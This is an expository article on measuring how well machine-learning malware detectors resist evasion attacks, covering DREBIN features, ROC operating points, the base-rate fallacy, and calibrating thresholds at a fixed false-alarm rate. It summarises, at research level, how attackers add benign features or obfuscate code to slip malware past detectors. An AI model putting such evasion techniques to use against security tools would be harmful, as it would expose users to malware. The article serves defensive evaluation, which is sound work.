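# Evaluating evasion attacks on machine-learning malware detectors at a fixed low false-alarm rate

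## How a malware detector decides, and what an evasion attack changes

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for instance by stealing their data or sending text messages at their expense. A malware detector examines a file and judges whether it is malware. Older detectors look for patterns that analysts wrote by hand. A machine-learning detector learns its own patterns from a large collection of files already labeled harmless or malicious, so it may catch malware that no analyst has seen. But someone can get a malicious file past the detector by altering the file in the right places without stopping the harm it does. Researchers call this an evasion attack, and to measure how well a detector resists one, they use a few quantities that come from how the detector decides.

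### From an app to a score

More detectors are built on DREBIN than on any other way of representing Android apps, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). The name refers to three easily confused things: a detector first presented in 2014, the collection of apps behind it, and the scheme that turns an app into features.

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues introduced the scheme in *Drebin* (2017). Their program reads an app without running it (static analysis) and collects eight kinds of text strings. Four kinds come from the manifest, a file that every Android app includes to describe itself to the system: the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the compiled code: calls to restricted operating-system functions, the permissions those calls use, calls that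 are common in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the whole collection of apps becomes one feature, which gave roughly 545,000 features. An app is represented as a list of that many zeros and ones. For example, the position for the permission to send text messages holds a 1 if the app requests that permission and a 0 otherwise.

Most positions are 0 for any one app, and many carry little information. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) extracted the features again and found more than a million. They kept the 10,000 that best separated malware from harmless apps and lost no significant accuracy. But a string with no position on the shortened list cannot affect the score. On Hypercube, a newer collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, Herzog and colleagues found that a list of 10,000 features retained a median of 28%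 of an app's strings in the training year.

To get a score, the DREBIN detector uses a linear support vector machine, a learning method that gives each feature a weight so that malware and harmless apps fall on opposite sides of a boundary with as wide a gap as possible. The score is the sum of the weights of the features that are present:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the list of zeros and ones, w holds the weights and d is the number of features. Positive weights push the app towards "malicious" and negative weights push it towards "harmless". Arp and colleagues give the largest weights for FakeInstaller, a malware family that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium numbers. The top five are 1.12, 0.84, 0.57, 0.52 and 0.50, and three of them plainly concern text messaging. An app with only those five features would score 3.55.

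The detector flags every file that scores at or above a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 2, it flags the app that scored 3.55 as malware. Neural networks compute their scores in a more complicated way, but they typically also compare a continuous score with a threshold.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A file is either malware or harmless, and the detector either flags it or does not, so a test has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, but their rates match the main result for DREBIN.

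| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 470 (detected) | 30 (missed) | 500 |
| Harmless files | 100 (false alarms) | 9,900 (correctly passed) | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of malware that the detector flags, here 470 of 500, or 94%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless files that the detector flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Test error is the share of all files that the detector gets wrong, here 130 of 10,500, or about 1.2%. Because most of the files are harmless, test error can be low even when the detector misses most malware. A detector that never flagged anything would have a test error of only 4.8% on these files.

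Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold can increase the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but never decreases either. Plotting detection rate against false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each threshold in use corresponds to a point on that curve, called an operating point, which researchers usually identify by its false-alarm rate, as in "94% detection at 1% FPR".

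That figure is from the original DREBIN test. Arp and colleagues collected 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones between August 2010 and October 2012. They trained on about two thirds of the apps, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their detector caught 94% of the malware, while the earlier static methods they compared it with caught 10% to 50%. Such a comparison needs an equal false-alarm rate because a detector can catch more malware by raising more false alarms.

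Which apps count as harmless is also partly a convention. Arp and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two of ten anti-virus scanners flagged it, and they excluded adware. In their own version of the data, Demontis and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least five scanners flagged it and as harmless only if none did, which gave them 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. A 1% false-alarm rate is therefore not quite the same in the two studies, because they treat apps flagged by only a few scanners differently.

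### Evasion as a constrained problem

An evasion attack leaves the detector alone and changes the file. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, put this as an optimisation problem: find the altered sample with the lowest score that still lies within a set distance of the original. With x for the original malware's features and x′ for the altered version's, the problem reads:

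minimise f(x′), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ Ω(x)

The perturbation budget ε is the most change the attacker may make to one file. For binary features, the natural distance is the number of features that differ, so ε = 10 allows up to ten changes. Ω(x) stands for the changes that are allowed at all, chiefly those that keep the program working. The attack succeeds if f(x′) falls below the threshold.

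An attack that seeks the lowest score its budget allows is a harder test of a detector than one that stops just under the threshold because, as Biggio and colleagues argue, the defender can stop a file that barely passes by lowering the threshold slightly.

In the FakeInstaller example, suppose two features common in harmless apps each have a weight of −0.9 (again an invented number). Adding both lowers the score from 3.55 to 1.75, below the threshold of 2, although every suspicious feature is still there. Real detectors of this type are about as fragile. When Demontis and colleagues attacked DREBIN with full knowledge of its weights, its detection rate at 1% FPR dropped to 60% after two feature changes. One change could lower the score by as much as 2.5 on average. They also trained a variant with capped weights, so that no single feature counted for much, and the same drop took fifteen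 changes.

In image recognition, where much of this mathematics was developed, the budget ε is meant to keep the altered picture looking unchanged to a person. That reason does not apply to malware. As *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out, the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so a heavily modified file can be about as useful to the attacker as a lightly modified one. The case for a budget in malware is instead that each change takes the attacker effort, and that many changes are more likely to break the program or leave traces. This argument is looser than the one for images and does not imply a particular value of ε, which is a good reason to test many values.

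Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target detector. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats this as the worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the detector's internals are hidden, and the attacker either queries the detector or alters files to evade a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hopes they also evade the real detector.

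### Why the attacker often may only add

Many studies let the attacker switch features from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Formally, this adds the condition that no feature of x′ may be lower than in x. Biggio and colleagues gave a practical reason in their work on malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

The reason is similar for Android, though less absolute. In their 2017 study, Demontis and colleagues examined the DREBIN features and judged that adding features is generally safe. An extra permission in the manifest, for example, does not affect what the app already does. Removing features is riskier, because an app that loses a permission loses whatever depended on it, and a botched removal of a function call can make Android shut the app down. The study still included a second set of tests in which the attacker could also remove features found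 in the code, but not those in the manifest.

The addition-only rule is thus a modelling choice, and it can decide the result. Some detectors are monotone, which means that adding features cannot lower their score. No addition-only attack can bring a flagged file below such a detector's threshold, whatever the budget. Herzog and colleagues propose a monotone detector, and none of the five families of attack in their benchmark evaded it. They state that an attacker could also remove or disguise existing features and that their tests leave this out, so the result covers additions only.

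### Changing the features and changing the program

So far the attacker has been editing a list of zeros and ones, which researchers call a feature-space attack. A real attacker has to edit a program, which they call a problem-space attack. Which kind was tested is one of the main things to check when reading an evasion result.

The trouble is that the road from program to features runs one way. Any app yields exactly one feature list, but a given list may match many apps or none. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) warns that working back from an altered list can produce an app that does not function. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what a valid altered program has to satisfy:

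- The attacker must be able to make the changes with the transformations available, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- The program must keep the behaviour that matters, which researchers can check only by testing, since no general method can prove that two programs behave alike.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive ordinary clean-up that involves no machine learning, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

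Meeting these conditions usually adds features the attacker didn't intend. Code that supplies one useful feature may need other code to run, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker aims for x + δ, the finished program has x + δ + η, where η represents the side-effect features. These can raise or lower the score and use up some of the budget.

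They prove that an evasive program can exist only if an evasive feature list exists under the corresponding feature-level rules, but that the list's existence does not guarantee the program's. The guarantee also requires that the attacker know how to produce every allowed feature list by changing the program. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but it does not hold in general for software.

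A feature-space attack therefore gives, at best, an upper limit on evasion. It gives that limit only if the feature-level rules allow everything the real attacker can do, which an addition-only rule may not, and if the search finds the lowest score. An exact solution is available for a linear detector with yes-or-no features, but the search can get stuck on a neural network, and the measured evasion may then be too low.

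The size of the gap in practice is less settled. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of the DREBIN feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues built the modified apps by adding code from harmless ones. Every malicious app that their tool processed without an error got past both the detector and the version with capped weights. They installed and ran the modified apps on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test and not a check of every path through the app. Their attacker had no fixed limit on the number of added features, so the result shows that working evasive apps exist but not how many exist at a small ε.

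Detectors that watch a program run add a further complication, because the same file can behave differently each time it runs. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues found in *Tarallo* that evading the classifier on one recorded run may not be enough to evade it when the file runs again. Of their modified files, 89% kept their original behaviour.

Some evaluations now score the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android detectors with one track for each. Both tracks require a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on harmless apps. The feature track measures detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes. The program track uses attacks that modify the apps themselves, changing at most 100 features.

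## Why the false-alarm rate is fixed before evasion is counted

Most of the results so far were reported at a stated false-alarm rate, usually 1%. Researchers choose the rate first, find the threshold that gives it, and only then count how much altered malware goes unflagged. They work in this order for three reasons. First, harmless files are far more common than malware, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Second, any detector can reduce evasion by flagging more files. Third, an evasion attack alters only malware, so the false-alarm rate is a stable point of comparison. These reasons support fixing some rate but not 1% in particular, a choice that owes a good deal to habit.

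### Harmless files vastly outnumber malware

Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and catches 950 (95%) of the malicious ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless files, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags 999 harmless files, and 48.7% of its flags are correct.

Researchers call the share of flags that are correct the precision. With π for the share of malware among the scanned files, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is:

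precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When malware is rare, π is tiny and 1 − π is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on F. In the example, perfect detection at a 1% false-alarm rate would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 48.7%.

People often overlook this and take a 1% false-alarm rate to mean that 99% of alarms are right. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is π. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for systems that search records of computer activity for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the system catches all of them,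 its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. If it catches 70%, the share of real alarms drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to them.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the imbalance is less extreme. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give the example of one attack for every 100 harmless events. A system with 99% detection and 1% false alarms then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the base-rate fallacy to be fully present in 10% of them. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote these papers, and 77% of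 those who replied agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security research. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on real Python packages. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download and build into their own software, and most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI. The researchers first tested their detector on a benchmark of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless packages, where it caught about 95% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the two classes were nearly equal in size, precision was about 99%. They then ran the detector on 122,398 releases uploaded to PyPI over 80 days, of which only 354 were malicious. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, it caught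 242 malicious releases and raised 1,210 false alarms, a precision of 16.7%. Detection also fell to 68%, but this explains little of the drop in precision, because even at 95% detection precision would have been only about 22%.

The argument depends on malware being rare, but the share of files that are malicious is often a guess. Axelsson describes his probabilities as subjective. If one file in ten were malicious, a detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would have a precision of 91%, and false alarms would be a minor problem. The share surely differs between an app store, a mail server and a folder of files an analyst already suspects.

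One can also object that the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. A site that handles alarms better could tolerate more of them. This helps less with malware scanners that act on their own. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, point out that a false alarm can block or remove a file that the system needs, as well as wearing out users with warnings.

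Both objections bear on how low the rate should be. Neither is a reason to leave it out of the evaluation.

### A detector that flags everything is never evaded

A detector whose threshold is set below the lowest possible score flags every file. Its evasion rate is zero at any perturbation budget, but it is useless because it also flags every benign file. Axelsson notes that, similarly, an intrusion detection system that calls every event an intrusion has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0 on both. These two points therefore lie on every ROC curve. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the basic difficulty of the field as catching every attack while avoiding every false alarm, since either is easy alone.

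A lower evasion rate could come from a better detector or simply from a lower threshold. Nobody would publish the extreme case, a detector that flags everything, but milder cases are a practical concern.

Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, show how much the threshold can matter. They attacked PDFRATE, which scores PDF files from 0 to 1 and has a default threshold of 0.5 for flagging them. Their attack, EvadeHC, repeatedly alters a malicious PDF, guided only by whether the detector accepts each version and whether that version still behaves maliciously when opened in an isolated test system. At the default threshold, it evaded PDFRATE with all 500 malicious files in the test.

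They then lowered the threshold and gave each attack at most 2,500 queries to the detector per file. EvadeHC's evasion rate was still 100% at a threshold of 0.45, but it fell to 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35. Two other attacks did worse, falling to 26% and 5%. A file that had not evaded the detector after 2,500 queries counted as a failure, so an attacker who could make more queries might have got more files through.

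Changing the threshold by 0.1 cut evasion by almost two thirds, even though the detector's features and training stayed the same. A new detector could therefore look much harder to evade than PDFRATE only because its designers had set a stricter threshold.

Dang and colleagues did not measure how the lower threshold affected false alarms. They cite a report by PDFRATE's developers that any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gives about the same accuracy, because most files score close to 0 or 1. This is weak evidence about false alarms because, in a collection of mostly harmless files, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% produces ten times as many false alarms but lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Dang and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds as a possible defence and say the idea needs further study.

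If the developers are right that the lower threshold adds almost no false alarms, fixing the false-alarm rate still gives PDFRATE full credit for that improvement. When hardly any harmless PDFs score between 0.35 and 0.5, the threshold that yields a given false-alarm rate can sit at 0.35 or lower, and researchers will test the detector there. A detector with many harmless files just below its threshold could not lower it as far at the same false-alarm rate.

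In some settings, a defender may still sensibly accept more false alarms in exchange for less evasion. The defender then needs results at several stated false-alarm rates to see how much evasion falls as false alarms increase.

### The attacker changes only malware

An evasion attack does not change the harmless files in the test, the scores the detector gives them, or the threshold. The false-alarm rate therefore stays the same, whatever the perturbation budget.

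Montaruli and colleagues kept the benchmark's harmless packages and replaced each malicious one with an obfuscated version, in which the source code looks different but does the same thing. For each detector, an automated search used the detector's score to choose the alterations. All figures below are detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | Original malware | Obfuscated malware |
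|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (hand-written rules) | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost, trained on obfuscated malware as well | 95.64% | 86.81% |

XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the best of the ordinary detectors. Under attack, its evasion rate rose from 4.73% to 75.70%. The attack caused the whole increase, because the harmless packages and the threshold were the same in both tests. The last row gives the results after the researchers added obfuscated malware to the training data. Detection under attack recovered to 86.81%, and detection of the original malware did not fall. Retraining changes the scores, so the researchers had to set a new threshold, but the same 1% limit applied to both versions. The attack used the same kinds of alteration as the training data, so the result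 does not show how well the retrained detector would handle other kinds.

Precision is less suitable as the fixed quantity because an attack changes it even when the harmless files stay the same. In the example with a million files, a fall in detection from 95% to 24% at a 1% false-alarm rate cuts precision from 8.7% to 2.3%. Keeping precision fixed would mean moving the threshold every time the attack got stronger. Test error also changes under attack, by an amount that depends on the proportions of malicious and harmless files in the test.

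The false-alarm rate stays fixed only if neither the attacker nor the defender changes the rest of the system. An attacker who tampers with the training data, known as poisoning, can change the scores of harmless files. A defender who notices an attack may lower the threshold or retrain the detector. Both happen in practice, but they differ from an evasion attack on a finished detector and need separate measurements.

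A more serious limit is that a false-alarm rate depends on which harmless files it is measured on. Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,596 harmless package releases used by a large software company. The threshold that gave 10% false alarms on PyPI uploads flagged 46 of these releases, or 2.9%. The threshold for 1% flagged two, or 0.13%. Presumably the established packages that a company relies on look less suspicious than the average new upload. So two studies that both report results "at 1%" may use thresholds of quite different strictness. The comparison is sound when the detectors are tested on the same harmless files.

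### What the area under the ROC curve hides

Researchers can avoid choosing an operating point by reporting the area under the whole ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

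Nobody would run a malware scanner with a false-alarm rate of 40% or 70%, yet those rates count as much in the average as the useful ones. Rates below 1% get one hundredth of the weight.

An attack can defeat a detector at a false-alarm rate of 1% while barely lowering the area under the ROC curve. If a detector gives every malicious file a higher score than any harmless file, the area is 1. Suppose an attacker then alters the malware until 2% of harmless files score higher than each altered file. The area falls only to 0.98, which still looks excellent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the threshold lies above all the altered malware, so detection falls from 100% to zero and the evasion rate is 100%.

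Arp, Quiring and colleagues make a related point with an artificial dataset of one attack per 100 harmless events. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the low precision would make the detector impractical for many uses. They still consider the area under the curve useful for comparing detectors, provided that researchers draw the curve and compute the area only up to a tractable false-alarm rate. With a cut-off at 1%, this bounded area would fall to zero in the example above. It is a much better summary than the full area, but it still averages over many thresholds, and a detector in use has only one.

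The same paper recommends precision together with the detection rate, but warns that precision misleads if malware makes up a larger share of the test set than it does in real life. The Python benchmark has this problem, since almost half its packages are malicious.

### Which rate to fix

Research results cluster around 1%. Here is the example with a million files again, with detection held at 95% for the sake of the arithmetic:

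| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 4,995 | 16.0% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90.5% |

False-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% are all bad for someone who has to check the flagged files. The choice among them matters when comparing studies, because detecting malware is easier at 2% than at 0.5%, but it makes little difference to whether the detector is usable on a stream of files like this one.

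A more practical way to choose a rate is to divide the number of false alarms that people can handle by the number of harmless files they scan. Montaruli and colleagues give both numbers for PyPI. The registry introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives. According to earlier interviews they cite, its maintainers can spare about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, and each alert takes roughly a minute. During a second, 37-day trial, the registry received around 17,000 harmless releases a week. Twenty false alarms out of 17,000 releases is a rate of about 0.12%, and the study sets the PyPI detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1%.

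For a security team inside a company, the study chooses a false-alarm rate of 10%, because the detector had caught about 90% of the malware on PyPI at that rate. The team can tolerate a rate so far above 0.1% because it watches only the packages that its own products use, around 300 releases a week in the trial. The trial produced 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, and even the threshold for 30% would have produced only about 3.5 a day. The team also has more reason to fear a miss, since a malicious package would go straight into the company's software. The study could not measure detection in the trial because the company's packages contained no malware.

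The results for the PyPI trial, which included 216 malicious releases, show how much detection a lower rate costs:

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | False alarms | Malware caught | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,478 | 208 | 96.30% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 90.74% | 2.10% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 83.33% | 18.73% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 42.59% | 53.18% |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 35.65% | 68.75% |

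At a 1% false-alarm rate, the maintainers would face about 148 false alarms a week, or two and a half hours of work. At 0.1%, they would face about 15, but the detector then misses more than half of the malware before anyone tries to evade it. The study treats this as acceptable because a registry can tolerate misses.

Its claim that the work fits into 20 minutes a week is a little optimistic. The estimate of 15 minutes covers only false alarms, but a reviewer has to look at every alert to find out whether it is false. Including all 173 alerts raises the estimate to about 33 minutes a week.

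Antivirus products on personal computers also need low false-alarm rates because they scan so many files. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, a scanner with a 1% rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, and one with a 0.01% rate would still flag ten. Rigaki and Garcia compared their models at fixed rates of 1% or lower for a similar reason.

Finished antivirus products are hard to test at a fixed false-alarm rate. The attacker Rigaki and Garcia consider can scan a file with an antivirus program and learn only whether the program flags it as malicious. Without a score, a researcher can't adjust the threshold, so the product stays at the operating point its maker chose. Rigaki and Garcia tested four products. Most versions of one attack evaded two of them more than 40% of the time, but none did very well against the other two. Those two may have better detectors, or they may just flag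 more files overall. Telling which would require each product's false-alarm rate.

### Whether 1% is only a convention

The objection that 1% is a convention is largely correct. Montaruli and colleagues say they use it in their main comparison because it is "common practice in the literature" and allows a fair comparison. The settings they recommend to users are 0.1% and 10%.

If every study reports detection at a conventional false-alarm rate, such as 1%, on the same files, readers can rank the detectors at that rate. The ranking may change at other rates because ROC curves can cross. Suppose one detector catches 90% of altered malware at a 1% false-alarm rate and 30% at 0.1%, while another catches 85% and 70% (all invented figures). The first ranks higher at 1%, but the second is much better for anyone who needs a 0.1% rate, and a comparison at 1% would not show this.

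Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate is an upper limit on detection at lower rates, because lowering the rate means raising the threshold, which never increases detection. The XGBoost detector that caught 24.30% of obfuscated packages at 1% would therefore catch at most 24.30% of the same packages at 0.1%, and possibly far fewer. In the PyPI trial, the same reduction in the false-alarm rate cut the final model's detection of unaltered malware by about half, so robustness measured at 1% may not carry over to 0.1%.

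These are good reasons to report results at a second false-alarm rate, chosen for the detector's users, alongside the conventional 1%. The main obstacle is the number of harmless files this requires. Montaruli and colleagues divided their benchmark into five parts and tested on one part at a time, which left about 674 harmless packages in each test. With that many packages, a 1% rate corresponds to about seven false alarms and a 0.1% rate to less than one.

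## Setting the threshold and knowing how exact it is

A stated false-alarm rate is an estimate. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of a sample of harmless files. The share it flags among other harmless files usually differs a little and sometimes differs a lot. The size of the sample determines how large the error from chance is likely to be. Using the wrong kind of harmless files can cause a much larger error, which a bigger sample of the same kind does not reduce.

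### From harmless scores to a frozen threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside harmless files that play no part in training, called calibration files here. Keep other harmless files, and the malware to be attacked, for the test.
2. Finish training the detector, score the calibration files and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate F. With n calibration files, put the threshold at the k-th highest score, where k = F × n. For a rate of 0.5% and 10,000 files, that is the 50th highest score.
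4. Freeze the threshold. Apply it to the harmless test files and report the share it flags, which is the realised false-alarm rate.
5. Attack the malware and count the altered files that score below the frozen threshold.

The detector must not have been trained on the calibration files, because training lowers the scores of the harmless files it uses. A threshold based on those scores would be too low for other files. The actual false-alarm rate would then be higher than the stated rate, and evasion would look rarer than it is at the stated rate.

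Setting the threshold requires only harmless files, not malware. Berlin (2026) counts this as an advantage in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, because harmless files are plentiful and change slowly, while nobody can list future attacks.

Each model needs its own threshold, and so does each hardened version, because retraining changes the scores. If retraining only raised every file's score by 0.3, fewer altered files would get past the old threshold, but the improvement would disappear once the threshold also rose by 0.3. Berlin therefore recalibrates every new release and converts its scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 always corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When comparing defences, it also helps to calibrate all the models on the same harmless files, as Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) did in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors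 Be Made Robust?*

### Choosing the threshold on the test files

Researchers often skip the calibration files and instead draw the ROC curve for the test files, find the point where the false-alarm rate is 1%, and report the detection rate there. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that all the earlier malware studies they knew of had either done this or not specified their approach.

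The shortcut guarantees that the false-alarm rate on the test files matches the target, so the test cannot show whether the detector would meet the target on new files, which is what someone who installs it needs to know. Nguyen and colleagues compared the shortcut with the proper procedure on two large collections of Windows programs. The choice of procedure could change the detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the false-alarm rate fell.

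The table gives their results for the larger collection, whose test set has 2.8 million harmless files. Each detector averages the scores of five models, either neural networks or sets of decision trees. The researchers aimed for 0.9 times each target to leave a safety margin.

| Target rate | Trees: realised rate | Trees: detection | Networks: realised rate | Networks: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
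| 1% | 1.175% | 80.6% | 0.866% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 52.6% | 0.097% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.0043% | 23.0% | 0.0089% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.0004% | 80.2% |

At the 0.1% target, the tree-based detector raised about 50% more false alarms than it should have. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the realised rate of 0.149% represents more than 4,200 false alarms, and a count that large has a sampling error of only about 3%. More likely, the harmless test files differed from the calibration files in a way that affected the trees much more than the networks. The shortcut would have hidden this excess. At the 0.001% target, the realised rates are based on only 11 and 12 false alarms, so chance alone could explain much of the difference from the target.

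Nguyen and colleagues also propose a combined measure that subtracts the relative overshoot from the detection rate:

C = D − max(F_realised − F_target, 0) / F_target

At the 0.1% target, this penalty cuts the tree-based detector's result from 0.53 to 0.03. The choice of penalty is subjective, and a detector is easier to judge when a study reports the two rates separately.

The shortcut of setting thresholds on the test files has some merit when the only aim is to rank detectors. It gives them all the same false-alarm rate on the same files, whereas frozen thresholds may leave one at 0.4% and another at 0.6%. Nguyen and colleagues accept drawing a whole ROC curve from test files, but they object to presenting one point on it as the performance a user can expect. To rank detectors and also estimate that performance, a study can freeze the thresholds, report the realised false-alarm rates and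 add the ROC curves.

### How many harmless files are enough

At a fixed threshold, each harmless file either raises a false alarm or does not, so the observed rate behaves like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. If F̂ is the rate observed in n files, an approximate 95% range for the true rate is:

F̂ ± 2 √(F̂(1 − F̂) / n)

With 50 false alarms in 10,000 files, F̂ is 0.5% and the range is 0.36% to 0.64%. The formula works poorly when there are few false alarms. For 5 in 1,000, it gives 0.05% to 0.95%, which is too low at both ends. Berlin recommends the Clopper–Pearson method for exact intervals. This method rules out a true rate only if, under that rate, the chance of the observed count or one more extreme in the same direction would be less than 2.5%.

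| Harmless files | False alarms | Observed rate | Exact 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.46% to 0.55% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.37% to 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.2% |

A study with 1,000 harmless files therefore cannot distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless files, the 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. A detector with true rate F has a (1 − F)ⁿ chance of raising none, and this chance falls to 5% when F is about 3/n. The bound is 0.03% for 10,000 files and 0.3% for 1,000. Each test on the Python benchmark had 674 harmless packages, which gives a bound of about 0.45%, so even zero false alarms there could not have confirmed a rate of 0.1%.

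Berlin uses the same formula to derive the number of harmless files needed to measure a low rate F to within a fraction r of its value, which is n ≈ 4/(r²F). Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 files, and a rate of 0.01% takes 640,000. Since n × F is the expected number of false alarms, k false alarms fix the rate to within about 2/√k of its value. Sixteen false alarms give a margin of 50%, 64 give 25% and 400 give 10%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a rate is unlikely to be accurate if the test set yields fewer than 100 false alarms, the number that gives a margin of 20%.

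These ranges apply to a threshold fixed in advance. In calibration, the count is fixed and the threshold depends on the sample, but the uncertainty is nearly the same. Setting the threshold at the k-th highest of n calibration scores also introduces a slight bias. The scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and a new harmless file is equally likely to land in any of them, so the true rate is k/(n + 1) on average, slightly below k/n. For the 50th of 10,000 scores, the relative difference is about one part in 10,000. Berlin uses a related correction based on the median and compares it with the sampling error. With 50,000 files and a 0.1% target, the correction changes the rate by about 0.6% of its value, while the sampling error is about 28% and can be reduced only by adding more harmless files.

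Checking the threshold on a second sample adds that sample's own error. If the calibration set and the test set each hold 10,000 harmless files and the target is 0.5%, a realised rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.7% is consistent with chance. Even a close match can be weak evidence that the threshold is accurate. In Berlin's test on credit-card transactions, a threshold calibrated to 0.01% on 59,706 legitimate transactions flagged 13 of 139,315 new ones. That rate, 0.0093%, is 7% below the target, but its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

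All of this assumes that the files are independent. Collections of harmless software often contain several versions of one program, or hundreds of files from one installation, and a detector that wrongly flags one of them may well flag the rest. Ten thousand such files can carry only as much information as a few thousand unrelated ones, which makes the true range wider than the formula gives.

### How a threshold error changes the evasion rate

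A threshold set too low makes evasion look rarer than it is at the stated false-alarm rate, and one set too high makes it look more common.

In the FakeInstaller example, adding two features lowered the app's score to 1.75, below the threshold of 2. If a slightly different sample of harmless apps had led the researchers to set the threshold at 1.7, the detector would still have flagged the app at a perturbation budget of two, and the attacker would have needed a third feature to evade it.

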